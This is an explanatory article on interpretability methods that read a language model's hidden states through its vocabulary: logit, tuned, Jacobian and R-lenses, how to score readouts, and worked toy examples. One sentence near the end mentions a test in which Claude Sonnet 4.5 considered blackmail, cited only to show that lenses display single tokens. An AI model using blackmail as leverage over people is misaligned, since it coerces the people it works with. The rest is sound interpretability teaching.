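# Reading Language Models Through Their Vocabulary: What Logit-Lens, Top-Token and Rank Results Can Show

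## How a hidden state becomes a list of words

A vocabulary readout is a way of inspecting a language model partway through its computation. An investigator takes a vector of numbers from one of the model's middle layers, converts it into a score for every word or word fragment the model can produce, and looks at which ones score highest. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies the internal computations of neural networks as well as their outputs. It is attractive because it turns several thousand numbers into a short list of words that anyone can read. For example, "spider" might appear near the top of the list while a model processes a riddle about a spider that never mentions the word. Whether this shows that the model has worked out the answer depends on how the list was produced.

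### From text to scores

A language model splits its input into pieces called tokens. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words are usually several. For example, the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that brings interpretability methods to non-experts. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 in OpenAI's GPT-2 and over 250,000 in the multilingual model BLOOM.

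The model first looks up a vector for each input token, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information only from the same position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Each part takes in a vector, computes a new one of the same length, and adds it to the original.

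The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. For one token position and a layer numbered ℓ,

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

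where h_0 is the embedding. The vector h_ℓ is the hidden state at that layer and position.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. It first normalises the vector to a standard scale. In the textbook version, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned adjustments to each entry. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that they are all positive and add up to 1. The model carries out these steps at every position of the input, although a chat user only sees the result at the last position.

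### The logit lens

A middle-layer hidden state has the same length as a final one, so nothing in the arithmetic stops an investigator from sending it through the same last steps. That is the logit lens:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

with the model's own final normalisation and its own unembedding matrix, both unchanged. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula from the model's real output. The true final logits come from norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add). Set those later additions to zero and the logit lens remains. The derivation assumes a model that normalises the input to each component and leaves the running sum alone, the so-called pre-LayerNorm design, which is by far the more common one among strong models.

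The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, on GPT-2. The largest version of that model has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. nostalgebraist ran a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper through it and printed the top token at each layer and position. The early guesses were mostly wrong but often sensible. After "model with 175", for example, "million" came first for a while, before the model settled on a comma (the abstract has "billion"). nostalgebraist also traced the rank of the model's eventual top token through the layers, and in most cases its rank had improved sharply by the middle of the network. Among the exceptions was a repetition of the unusual word "plasma", which the model predicted correctly but ranked far down the list until the very last layers. Belrose and colleagues describe the GPT-2 result as a roughly monotonic convergence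 on the final answer. In a teaching example from Northeastern University, successive readouts for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" similarly go from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" to "trumpet".

nostalgebraist imagined a network that performs exactly GPT-2's computation but rotates the vector at every layer before doing anything else. The logit lens would return gibberish for this network, even though all the information would survive. Two features of ordinary transformers help keep the coordinates similar from one layer to the next. First, each layer adds to the stream, so a layer that contributes nothing leaves the vector unchanged, and the coordinates stay the same unless training changes them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Elhage and colleagues add that information stays in the stream until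 a later component removes it.

These are reasons to expect rough agreement between the layers, but they don't guarantee it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, says that the logit lens is based on the assumption that representations use the same coordinates in all layers, and that the logit lens's output becomes uninterpretable in earlier layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the failure at middle layers well documented. Trained lenses and the Jacobian lens are meant to correct for it.

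The plain logit lens can still be the better choice for some questions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) acknowledges that this lens in effect treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing, and prefers it for that reason. The study measures how close each hidden state already is to one from which the answer can be read directly, and a lens trained to anticipate the later layers would blur that measurement.

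### A case worked by hand

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the final normalisation for now. The model's hidden states have two entries, and its vocabulary has four tokens. Each token's score is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix with the hidden state. The row for "bank" is (1, 1.5), so for the hidden state (1.0, 0.6) its score is 1 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.9.

| Token | Row of W_U | Score at (1.0, 0.6) | Rank | Score at (1.0, 0.8) | Rank | Score at (1.0, 1.2) | Rank |
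|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| bank | (1, 1.5) | 1.9 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| the | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 2.2 | 2 |
| money | (−1, 2) | 0.2 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.4 | 4 |

A token's rank is one plus the number of tokens that score higher, so the highest-scoring token has rank 1 (or 0 in software that counts from 0). That token is called the argmax, or top-1 token, however small its lead. In the first state the argmax is "river", and softmax gives it a probability of 36.5%, against 33.0% for "bank", 24.5% for "the" and 6.0% for "money". Recording only the argmax would omit the fact that "bank" was nearly as probable.

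If the second entry of the state rises from 0.6 to 0.8, "bank" takes first place and "river" drops from rank 1 to rank 2. At 1.2, "river" drops to rank 3, behind "the" as well. Its score stays at 2.0 throughout, because its row has a zero in the second place. A worse rank for a token may therefore mean that the hidden state has turned away from it, or only that other tokens' scores have risen, and the rank alone doesn't show which. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of four, far more tokens can overtake it.

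The same toy example shows how normalisation affects a readout. Rescaling alone changes the probabilities but not the ranks. Doubling the first state to (2.0, 1.2), for example, doubles every score and raises the probability of "river" from 36.5% to 43.6%. The learned adjustments can change the ranks too. If the final normalisation multiplied the first entry by 0.8 and the second by 1.2, the state (1.0, 0.6) would become (0.8, 0.72), and "bank" would rank above "river", with a score of 1.88 against 1.60.

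Published formulas for the logit lens differ in whether they include the model's final normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the formula as the unembedding matrix W_U times the hidden state, without normalisation. *TriLens* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinated answers, always applies the final normalisation first. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains that this step is included because the unembedding matrix received only normalised vectors during training. Before comparing ranks from two papers, it helps to check that both handled normalisation the same way.

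### Three claims that a readout may be offered for

Suppose the target token, the one whose presence would support the investigator's claim, is "river", and it has rank 1 in a middle layer of a real model. The weakest claim is that this lens can decode "river" from this hidden state. A stronger claim is that "river" appears because of what this prompt contains. The strongest is that the model uses this information to produce its output. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

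Decodability is the easiest to establish. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, is especially well suited to testing it because every correct intermediate value in its tasks is a vocabulary token. After each pass, the researchers can check whether the correct value is the argmax over the entire vocabulary. They train no extra decoder, so a hit reflects an alignment between the hidden state and the model's own output machinery. They still treat a high score only as representational evidence, and they pair it with interventions before making any causal claim. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models handle different scripts, warns that readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. It analyzes only the last ten layers and treats its findings there as a sign of decodability.

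That is enough for some purposes. *TriLens* feeds the entropy of each layer's readout (how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary) into its hallucination detector. The detector can work if this entropy correlates with hallucination, even if no one knows whether later layers depend on it.

Failing to decode information from a hidden state is much weaker evidence than succeeding. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small share of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information. Information in those other dimensions barely affects any token's score. Lincroft and colleagues note that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

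A single readout cannot show that a token is specific to the input, because some tokens score well on almost any input. Belrose and colleagues measured this on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021. They averaged the logit lens's probabilities over many texts, did the same for the model's real output, and computed the divergence between the two averages. It was 4 or 5 bits for most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from the same family. So the lens systematically favoured certain tokens, whatever the text was about. A readout can also depend on the input in a trivial way. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token at that position. To claim more than this, an investigator has to show that "river" ranks well on prompts where the hypothesis predicts it and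 badly on comparable prompts where it does not.

It is harder still to establish whether the model uses the information in a hidden state, because reading the state cannot show this. The logit lens decodes at most information that someone could recover from the state, and the model may never use it, which is why Barez and colleagues call the lens correlational. To test for use, an investigator has to change the state and see whether the output changes. In a demonstration in *PatchLens*, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20, over the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Copying that hidden state into a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", changed the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". A record of only the top-ranked token would have missed "Paris". The experiment shows that the hidden state as a whole was enough to change the answer,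 but not that the part the lens displayed as "Paris" was responsible, because the copy included everything else in the vector too.

An investigator who wants to defend any of these claims must make a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The lens comes first, because it determines what a score means. The score comes second, and might be the top token, the rank of the target token, or a measure that keeps the size of the lead. The investigator then chooses controls, which include other inputs and control tokens, meaning comparable words that the hypothesis gives no reason to expect ("desert", say, against "river"). Ranks often differ widely between prompts, so the investigator must also decide how to reduce them to one figure. If the study has several conditions, each with its own matching token, the investigator needs a rule for comparing them that allows for tokens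 that score well in every condition. It is best to settle all this before looking at the results, since choosing a layer or score for how well the target token did there would bias the results toward the hypothesis. The causal test comes last, because an intervention needs a particular layer, position and direction to act on, and the investigator uses the readouts to choose them.

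## Choosing the map from a middle layer to the vocabulary

Later lenses keep the logit lens's final normalisation and unembedding but correct the hidden state first. They all fit one formula, and so does the logit lens:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here A_ℓ is a square matrix and b_ℓ is a vector. Each layer has its own pair, which is the same for every prompt. In the logit lens, A_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b_ℓ is zero. Other lenses get A_ℓ and b_ℓ from training or derivatives, and the method affects what a high score for "river" is evidence of.

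### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix two faults in the logit lens. First, the logit lens arbitrarily treats the later layers' contribution as zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the model can come to rely on that vector, but the logit lens leaves it out. The tuned lens adds it back with the constant b_ℓ. Second, hidden states drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, the further apart two layers were, the less their patterns of variation had in common. The tuned lens corrects for this with the matrix A_ℓ, a learned change of coordinates from layer ℓ to the final layer. Papers often describe the tuned lens as one affine map per layer, meaning a matrix plus a constant.

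The language model stays frozen during training. For each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's distribution at layer ℓ and the model's final distribution. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. This trains the lens to predict the model's final output from a middle layer. Belrose and colleagues started each A_ℓ at the identity matrix and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 65 million tokens in all.

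### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in an output vector changes when one number in an input vector changes very slightly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their input is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and their outputs are the final-layer hidden states at that position and every later one:

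J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

To compute J_ℓ, they run a prompt through the model and then run one backward pass for each number in the final hidden state. They average the resulting slopes over positions, and then over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer, which takes the place of A_ℓ, while b_ℓ is zero:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

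The average includes later positions because a concept in a hidden state may only affect the text several words further on. It also covers multiple prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to output a word with its particular use of the concept in that prompt. Averaging keeps mostly the general part. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model in most of their experiments, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

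A token's J-lens vector is its row of the product W_U J_ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, if the learned scaling in the final normalisation is folded into W_U, this vector is the direction in which a small push raises the token's average score over contexts fastest. This follows because averaging the score's gradients over contexts gives the gradient of the average score.

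If J_ℓ is the identity, the hidden state is unchanged and the J-lens becomes the logit lens. *JLence*, a laptop reproduction of the method, confirmed this on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and found no numerical difference between the two lenses. The lenses also agree at the last layer. There, the derivative of a final hidden state with respect to itself is the identity matrix, and its derivative with respect to the final state at any other position is zero. J_ℓ averages these derivatives over all pairs of a position with itself or a later one. A text of S tokens has S(S + 1)/2 such pairs, and S of them pair a position with itself, so the average is the identity times 2/(S + 1). Normalisation removes this factor.

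The invented four-token model from the previous section shows how much the correction can change the result. The table below starts from the state (1.0, 0.6) and again leaves out normalisation. In the tuned lens, A_ℓ is the identity and b_ℓ is (0, 0.5), so the state becomes (1.0, 1.1). The J-lens matrix swaps the two entries, as if the later layers exchanged their roles, giving (0.6, 1.0).

| Token | Logit lens: score | Rank | Tuned lens: score | Rank | J-lens: score | Rank |
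|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| bank | 1.9 | 2 | 2.65 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| the | 1.6 | 3 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| money | 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.4 | 3 |

"River" ranks first, third or last depending on the map, although the hidden state is the same. The tuned lens's constant adds 0.75 to the score of "bank", 0.5 to "the", 1.0 to "money" and nothing to "river", whatever the prompt.

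### Two comparisons with opposite results

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on concepts that a model should compute but not say. They assembled six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, association, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept that appears neither in the input nor as the predicted output. For example, if a prompt describes Mars without naming it and asks for the planet's color, the model has to work out "Mars" on the way to "red". All the intermediate concepts are single tokens, and the researchers looked for them at one chosen position in each prompt.

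An intermediate counted as recovered at k if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. Searching every layer gives each lens many chances to succeed, including by luck. The share of intermediates recovered is pass@k. Each lens's overall score was the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

Suppose four intermediates have best ranks of 1, 3, 20 and 400, and k runs from 1 to 1,000. Then pass@1 is 25%, pass@10 is 50%, pass@100 is 75%, and the scaled area is about 0.63. Because k is on a logarithmic scale, moving an intermediate from rank 10 to rank 1 adds as much to the area as moving it from rank 1,000 to rank 100.

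The J-lens had the largest area on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and association, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens trailed both. It recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, where the readout positions were a period and a newline, because it forecasts the next token, which carries little information about the hidden concept at those positions.

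Gurnee and colleagues then measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token distribution, and the lenses ranked differently. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth. The J-lens was the worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than the uncorrected logit lens. They consider this a feature of the J-lens, because they didn't design it to anticipate the output.

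So which lens is better depends on what it should find. An investigator who wants to know when a model's prediction becomes "red" and one who wants to know whether "Mars" was an intermediate step would draw opposite conclusions from the same paper about which lens to use. The comparison also depends on who chooses the test. Belrose and colleagues evaluated the tuned lens on how well it predicts text and the final output, which is close to what they trained it to do. The J-lens's developers evaluated it on intermediates that are absent from the output, where a lens that predicts the output does badly.

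The ranking of lenses on next-token prediction may also depend on the model. In *JLence*, the logit lens agreed with the model's top token at least as often as the J-lens did in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens was ahead at layer 19, with 10.7% agreement against 2.7%, and it also led through layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9b. A tuned lens doesn't always improve on the logit lens either. *ModaLens* (2026), a study of medical models that take both images and text, needed a lens to follow the model's answer through 62 layers. The logit lens didn't track that answer until layer 46, and *ModaLens* reports that the tuned lens scored even lower on both datasets.

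### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

On the planet question, the J-lens's top token in Sonnet 4.5 went from "color" to "Mars" to "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. On a protein sequence, the J-lens showed a series of intermediate concepts, while the tuned lens gave the next letter. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers already contain signals about what kind of token the answer will be, and that the tuned lens then outputs the most likely token of that kind at every later layer. Intermediate concepts could still appear at lower ranks, as "Mars" did in some layers.

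A tuned lens is a kind of regression that learns which final outputs usually accompany a given hidden state. Some of those outputs arise only because later layers do further computation. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to the hidden state, and such a change is usually too small to trigger that computation.

An invented example shows how a regression and an average Jacobian can differ. Let x be a number in the hidden state that is 1 when the prompt involves Mars and 0 otherwise. The later layers set the score for "Mars" equal to x. They set the score for "red" to 0 when x is below 0.4 and to 1 when x is above 0.6, with a linear rise in between. Across prompts, both scores rise from 0 to 1 when x does, so a regression gives both words a slope of 1. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to x. Since x is always 0 or 1, such a change never affects the score for "red",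 and the average Jacobian gives "red" a slope of 0 and "Mars" a slope of 1. For a Mars prompt, the regression therefore produces both words, while the average Jacobian produces only "Mars".

A map fitted by regression can also include effects that come from elsewhere in the prompt. If another position usually supplies half of the answer, and its content tends to vary with the hidden state under study, the map attributes some of that position's effect to the hidden state. The derivative instead holds the other positions fixed at that layer.

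In early layers the tuned lens has a different problem. Through the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its token vectors pointed in almost the same directions as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions), but the two lenses almost never agreed on the top token. The cosine leaves out the constant b_ℓ, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero. A_ℓ therefore had almost no effect in these layers, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from a constant that is the same for every input.

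A constant can help this much because the logit lens is biased toward certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias, and a constant can cancel much of it without using any information about the prompt. A low divergence from the final output in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a tuned lens has extracted information from the hidden state.

The tuned lens does sometimes bring out intermediate steps. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* uses it to read what individual components add to the residual stream, rather than the whole hidden state. In one example, a small model completes "best of times" with "worst". The responsible components were legible from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens. One component at layer 5 decoded to "opposite", a step toward the answer. A map fitted to the output is a reasonable choice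 for tracing where a completion comes from. But this is one worked example, and because the map was trained to predict the output, "worst" at layer 3 might partly reflect what usually happens in later layers.

### Which concepts an average Jacobian favours

Two mathematical papers from 2026 try to explain what the J-lens picks up. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat it as an approximation to a regression. Let f(h) be the average of the present and future final-layer states that follow from a hidden state h. The best straight-line fit to f, in the sense of least squared error, has the slope

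W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(h) is the covariance of the hidden states. A result known as Stein's lemma implies that if hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian equals W* exactly.

The two slopes for "red" in the Mars example were 1 and 0 because x took only the values 0 and 1, which is far from a bell curve. If x followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 26% of prompts would have an x on the ramp, where the slope is 5. The average Jacobian and the regression slope for "red" would then both be about 1.3. The difference between the methods depends on how real hidden states are distributed. Even if they were Gaussian, a J-lens wouldn't be a tuned lens, because Belrose's objective concerns only the next-token distribution at the current position.

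Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer hidden states are known to be non-Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this by deriving an exact expression for the gap between the two slopes. In Qwen3-8B, they found that both this gap and the error from nonlinearity are smaller in layers closer to the output. So the regression account is probably a fair approximation in late layers and a poor one in early layers.

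Ostrow and colleagues start instead from what an average keeps. For any direction v in the hidden state, they write the strength of the lens's response as a product:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) and the context coherence ρ_c(v) both lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence is high when the push has the same effect at each later token position, and context coherence is high when it has the same effect across prompts. If a direction raises a token's score by 1 at one position and lowers it by 1 at the next, these effects cancel when averaged over positions, even if the model depends heavily on that direction.

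On this account, the J-lens favours concepts with large, steady effects that work the same way everywhere, such as a document's topic. It suppresses information that changes from word to word, such as each word's type, and information whose role depends on an instruction in the prompt. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants called ω-J-lenses, which pick up faster changes by weighting the later positions with a wave instead of equally. They also prove that the directions with the strongest response may account for almost none of the variation in hidden states or for almost all of it. In their experiments on simulated data and two-layer transformers, the lens ranked the hidden variables in nearly the order they had predicted. Nobody yet knows how well the predictions carry over to large models.

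Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs in Qwen3-8B accounted for most of the total effect on the average. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or its near neighbours ("short horizons"). Others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones ("sparse concepts"). The researchers then rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate reached the top ten. The average score over the six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1 with the strongest 20% of pairs, and fell to 16.5 with the strongest 1%. The multi-hop score didn't improve. They call the work unfinished, and they built each lens from only 200 examples.

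### Early layers and the R-lens

All the lenses studied by Gurnee and colleagues gave poor readouts in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the J-lens began to recover intermediates that the logit lens mostly missed. The logit lens began to recover them too from about 62%, and in the last few layers all three lenses converged on the model's next token.

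The noise in the early layers could mean that they don't yet contain anything that could be expressed in words, or that they do but the J-lens can't detect it. The error analysis by Yan and colleagues supports the second explanation, since the linear approximation is worst when many layers lie between the hidden state and the output.

The R-lens is meant to reduce that error. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes it as a modified backward pass that limits the accumulation of errors. It leaves the model's forward computation unchanged and alters only the slopes that are multiplied together in the backward pass. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes three rules for altering them. The normalisation rule treats the number that a layer divides by as a constant. The identity rule treats the nonlinear factor in an activation function as a constant,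 so the activation becomes multiplication by a constant. The half rule applies where the MLP multiplies two branches together, and gives each branch half of the credit. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* notes that the R-lens still uses the same unembedding matrix and vocabulary, but can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers.

The R-lens's developers report cleaner early readouts and fewer meaningless tokens. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" first appeared at the word "sushi" in layer 2 with the R-lens and in layer 14 with the J-lens. They found an advantage in every model they tested except the smallest of each type, and it grew with model size. These results count against the idea that early layers contain nothing readable. However, the altered slopes are no longer true derivatives, so an R-lens vector isn't guaranteed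 to be the direction that raises a token's score fastest.

Results for the J-lens also vary more between models than Sonnet 4.5 alone would suggest. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connected image encoders to language models and tested whether a lens could distinguish dogs from cats. The score was the share of patches on which "dog" beat "cat" in six dog images, minus the same share in six cat images, so a general preference for the word "dog" did not raise it. In one model, the J-lens distinguished the animals starting at the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In three smaller Qwen models, however, the J-lens was weak and the logit lens was stronger in the late layers.

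Models that repeatedly run the same layers show a similar split. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) asked such models to think of a sport without naming it. At layer 42 of one model, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already gave the right word, though with low probability. The paper selected these readouts as characteristic high-probability examples, so they don't show how often either lens succeeds.

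### A guide by question and depth

| Question | Lens to start with | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|
| What final output does this state point to? | Tuned lens | Any depth, with a check on the constant in early layers |
| How close is the state to a readable answer already? | Logit lens | Any depth |
| Which unspoken concept is the model working with? | J-lens, with the logit lens beside it | Middle layers up to the last few |
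| Does a concept appear very early? | R-lens, with the J-lens beside it | Roughly the first third |
| Is the model tracking something that changes from word to word? | An ω-J-lens, as an experiment | Not yet known for large models |

The logit lens is always worth running, because it needs no fitting and comparing it with a corrected readout shows how much of a result depends on the correction. Gurnee and colleagues built its replacement but still call it very useful in practice. With a tuned lens, an investigator should also look at the readout without the constant b_ℓ. If "river" ranks high because of the constant, it will tend to rank high on unrelated prompts too.

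Disagreement between two lenses can be informative. If the model is partway through a two-step question, we would expect the tuned lens to show "Red" and the J-lens to show "Mars" at the same layer. If "Mars" appears only under the J-lens, and only in the first few layers, it needs more support. The depth ranges come mostly from Sonnet 4.5, so for another model it is safer to find the useful layers using separate prompts whose intermediate answers are known.

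The time and data needed to fit a lens rarely decide which one to use. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a J-lens averaged over only 10 prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding intermediates. *JLence* computed the matrices for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes on a laptop, using a small set of texts. After that, each reading takes one extra matrix product, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes. However, a J-lens is specific to one version of a model, and *U-Space* treats each checkpoint as needing its own. Tuned lenses have still worked after some fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues moved one from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on it, and lost at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with a lens trained directly on Vicuna.

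These lenses can display only single-token targets. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 considered blackmail, the J-lens could only show the fragment "black". To display multi-token words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens with a vocabulary of about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it without using it, averaged the model's hidden states at the end of those passages, and measured how that average differs from the averages for other words. The template lens recovered "blackmail" whole. Like the tuned lens, though, it learns what a state looks like just before the model says a word, and it sometimes shows the final answer prematurely in early layers.

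## Choosing a score: top token, top k, rank or logit

After choosing a lens, investigators still have 50,000 logits for every layer and position, too many to publish, so they reduce them to a score for the target token. The usual scores measure different things, and two of them can move in opposite directions on the same data.

### Definitions

Here z(t) is the logit of the target token, z(c) is the logit of a control token, V is the vocabulary size, and G is the number of tokens with a strictly higher logit than the target.

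| Score | Definition | What it leaves out | Add a constant to every logit | Double every logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token (argmax) | The token with the highest logit | The size of its lead | Same | Same |
| hit@k | 1 if G is less than k, otherwise 0 | How far the target is from the cutoff | Same | Same |
| Rank | r = 1 + G | The gaps between logits | Same | Same |
| Reciprocal rank | 1/r | The gaps, and most differences outside the top ten | Same | Same |
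| Log rank | log₁₀ r | The gaps | Same | Same |
| Percentile | 1 − (r − 1)/(V − 1) | The gaps, and most differences near the top | Same | Same |
| Probability | exp z(t) divided by the sum of exp z over the vocabulary | Which tokens have the rest | Same | Changes |
| Logit difference | z(t) − z(c) | Every other token | Same | Doubles |
| Raw logit | z(t) | Every other token | Changes | Doubles |

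A logit is informative only when compared with other logits from the same readout, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the four-token model from the first section, adding 5 to every logit would raise the logit for "river" from 2.0 to 7.0, but the token's probability would stay at 36.5%.

Doubling every logit in that model changed the probabilities but not the ranks. It would also double every logit difference. If a lens skips the final normalisation, a longer hidden state produces larger logit differences even when it points in the same direction, so comparing logit differences between layers partly compares the lengths of their hidden states. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, notes that rescaling the residual stream at one layer can leave a network's function unchanged. A lens that applies the final normalisation also gives the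 same readout after such a rescaling.

These guarantees cover only changes that treat every token alike. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* divides each token's row of the unembedding matrix by the row's length, so that tokens and whole phrases can be compared on one scale. In the four-token model at the state (1.0, 0.6), this would give "the" a score of 1.13, "bank" 1.05 and "river" 1.00. "River" would drop from first place to third, although the hidden state is the same.

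### When a small change flips the top token

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show the logit of "river" minus the logit of "bank" at five layers for each of two prompts. No other token's logit is close to either.

| Layer | Prompt A: difference | Prompt A: top token | Prompt B: difference | Prompt B: top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.5 | bank | −1.5 | bank |
| 21 | −0.3 | bank | −1.3 | bank |
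| 22 | −0.1 | bank | −1.1 | bank |
| 23 | +0.1 | river | −0.9 | bank |
| 24 | +0.3 | river | −0.7 | bank |

The logit difference between the two words rises by 0.2 per layer in both prompts, but from different starting points. An investigator who looked only at the top tokens would therefore report a sudden switch to "river" at layer 23 in prompt A and no change in prompt B. The step from layer 22 to layer 23 in prompt A is no bigger than the others, and it moves "river" from 47.5% to 52.5% of the probability that the two words share.

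hit@k has the same problem at its own cutoff. A target that moves from rank 11 to rank 10 changes hit@10 from 0 to 1, while one that moves from rank 9,000 to rank 11 leaves it at 0.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, provide a real case in which the top answer conceals a large change. They added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual streams of two large open models, and asked each model whether it detected an injected thought. In many trials the model answered no. In those trials, the logit lens still showed a much higher ratio of p(yes) to p(no) in the middle layers than in runs without an injection, and the ratio fell again in the late layers. This ratio is a logit difference in another form, because the denominator of the softmax cancels:

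p(yes)/p(no) = exp(z(yes) − z(no))

A thousandfold increase in the ratio is therefore a shift of about 6.9 logits. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Lederman and Mahowald's main text says the ratio often increased by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but an appendix gives a factor of a million to a trillion for the same trials. They also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions that the models normally answer with "no", and the ratio mostly stayed at or below its usual level. So the injections didn't simply favour "yes" whatever the question. But even a huge ratio doesn't show that "yes" ranked near the top of the vocabulary, since both words could have had tiny probabilities.

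Ranks respond to smaller changes than the top token does, but the logit change needed to move up one place varies along the ranking. Suppose the logits of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the target token rises from 1.0 to 1.5 above the mean, it climbs from about rank 7,900 to about rank 3,300. If it rises from 4.0 to 4.5, it climbs only a place or so, because few tokens are left to overtake. On a base-10 log scale, the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.38 and 0.34.

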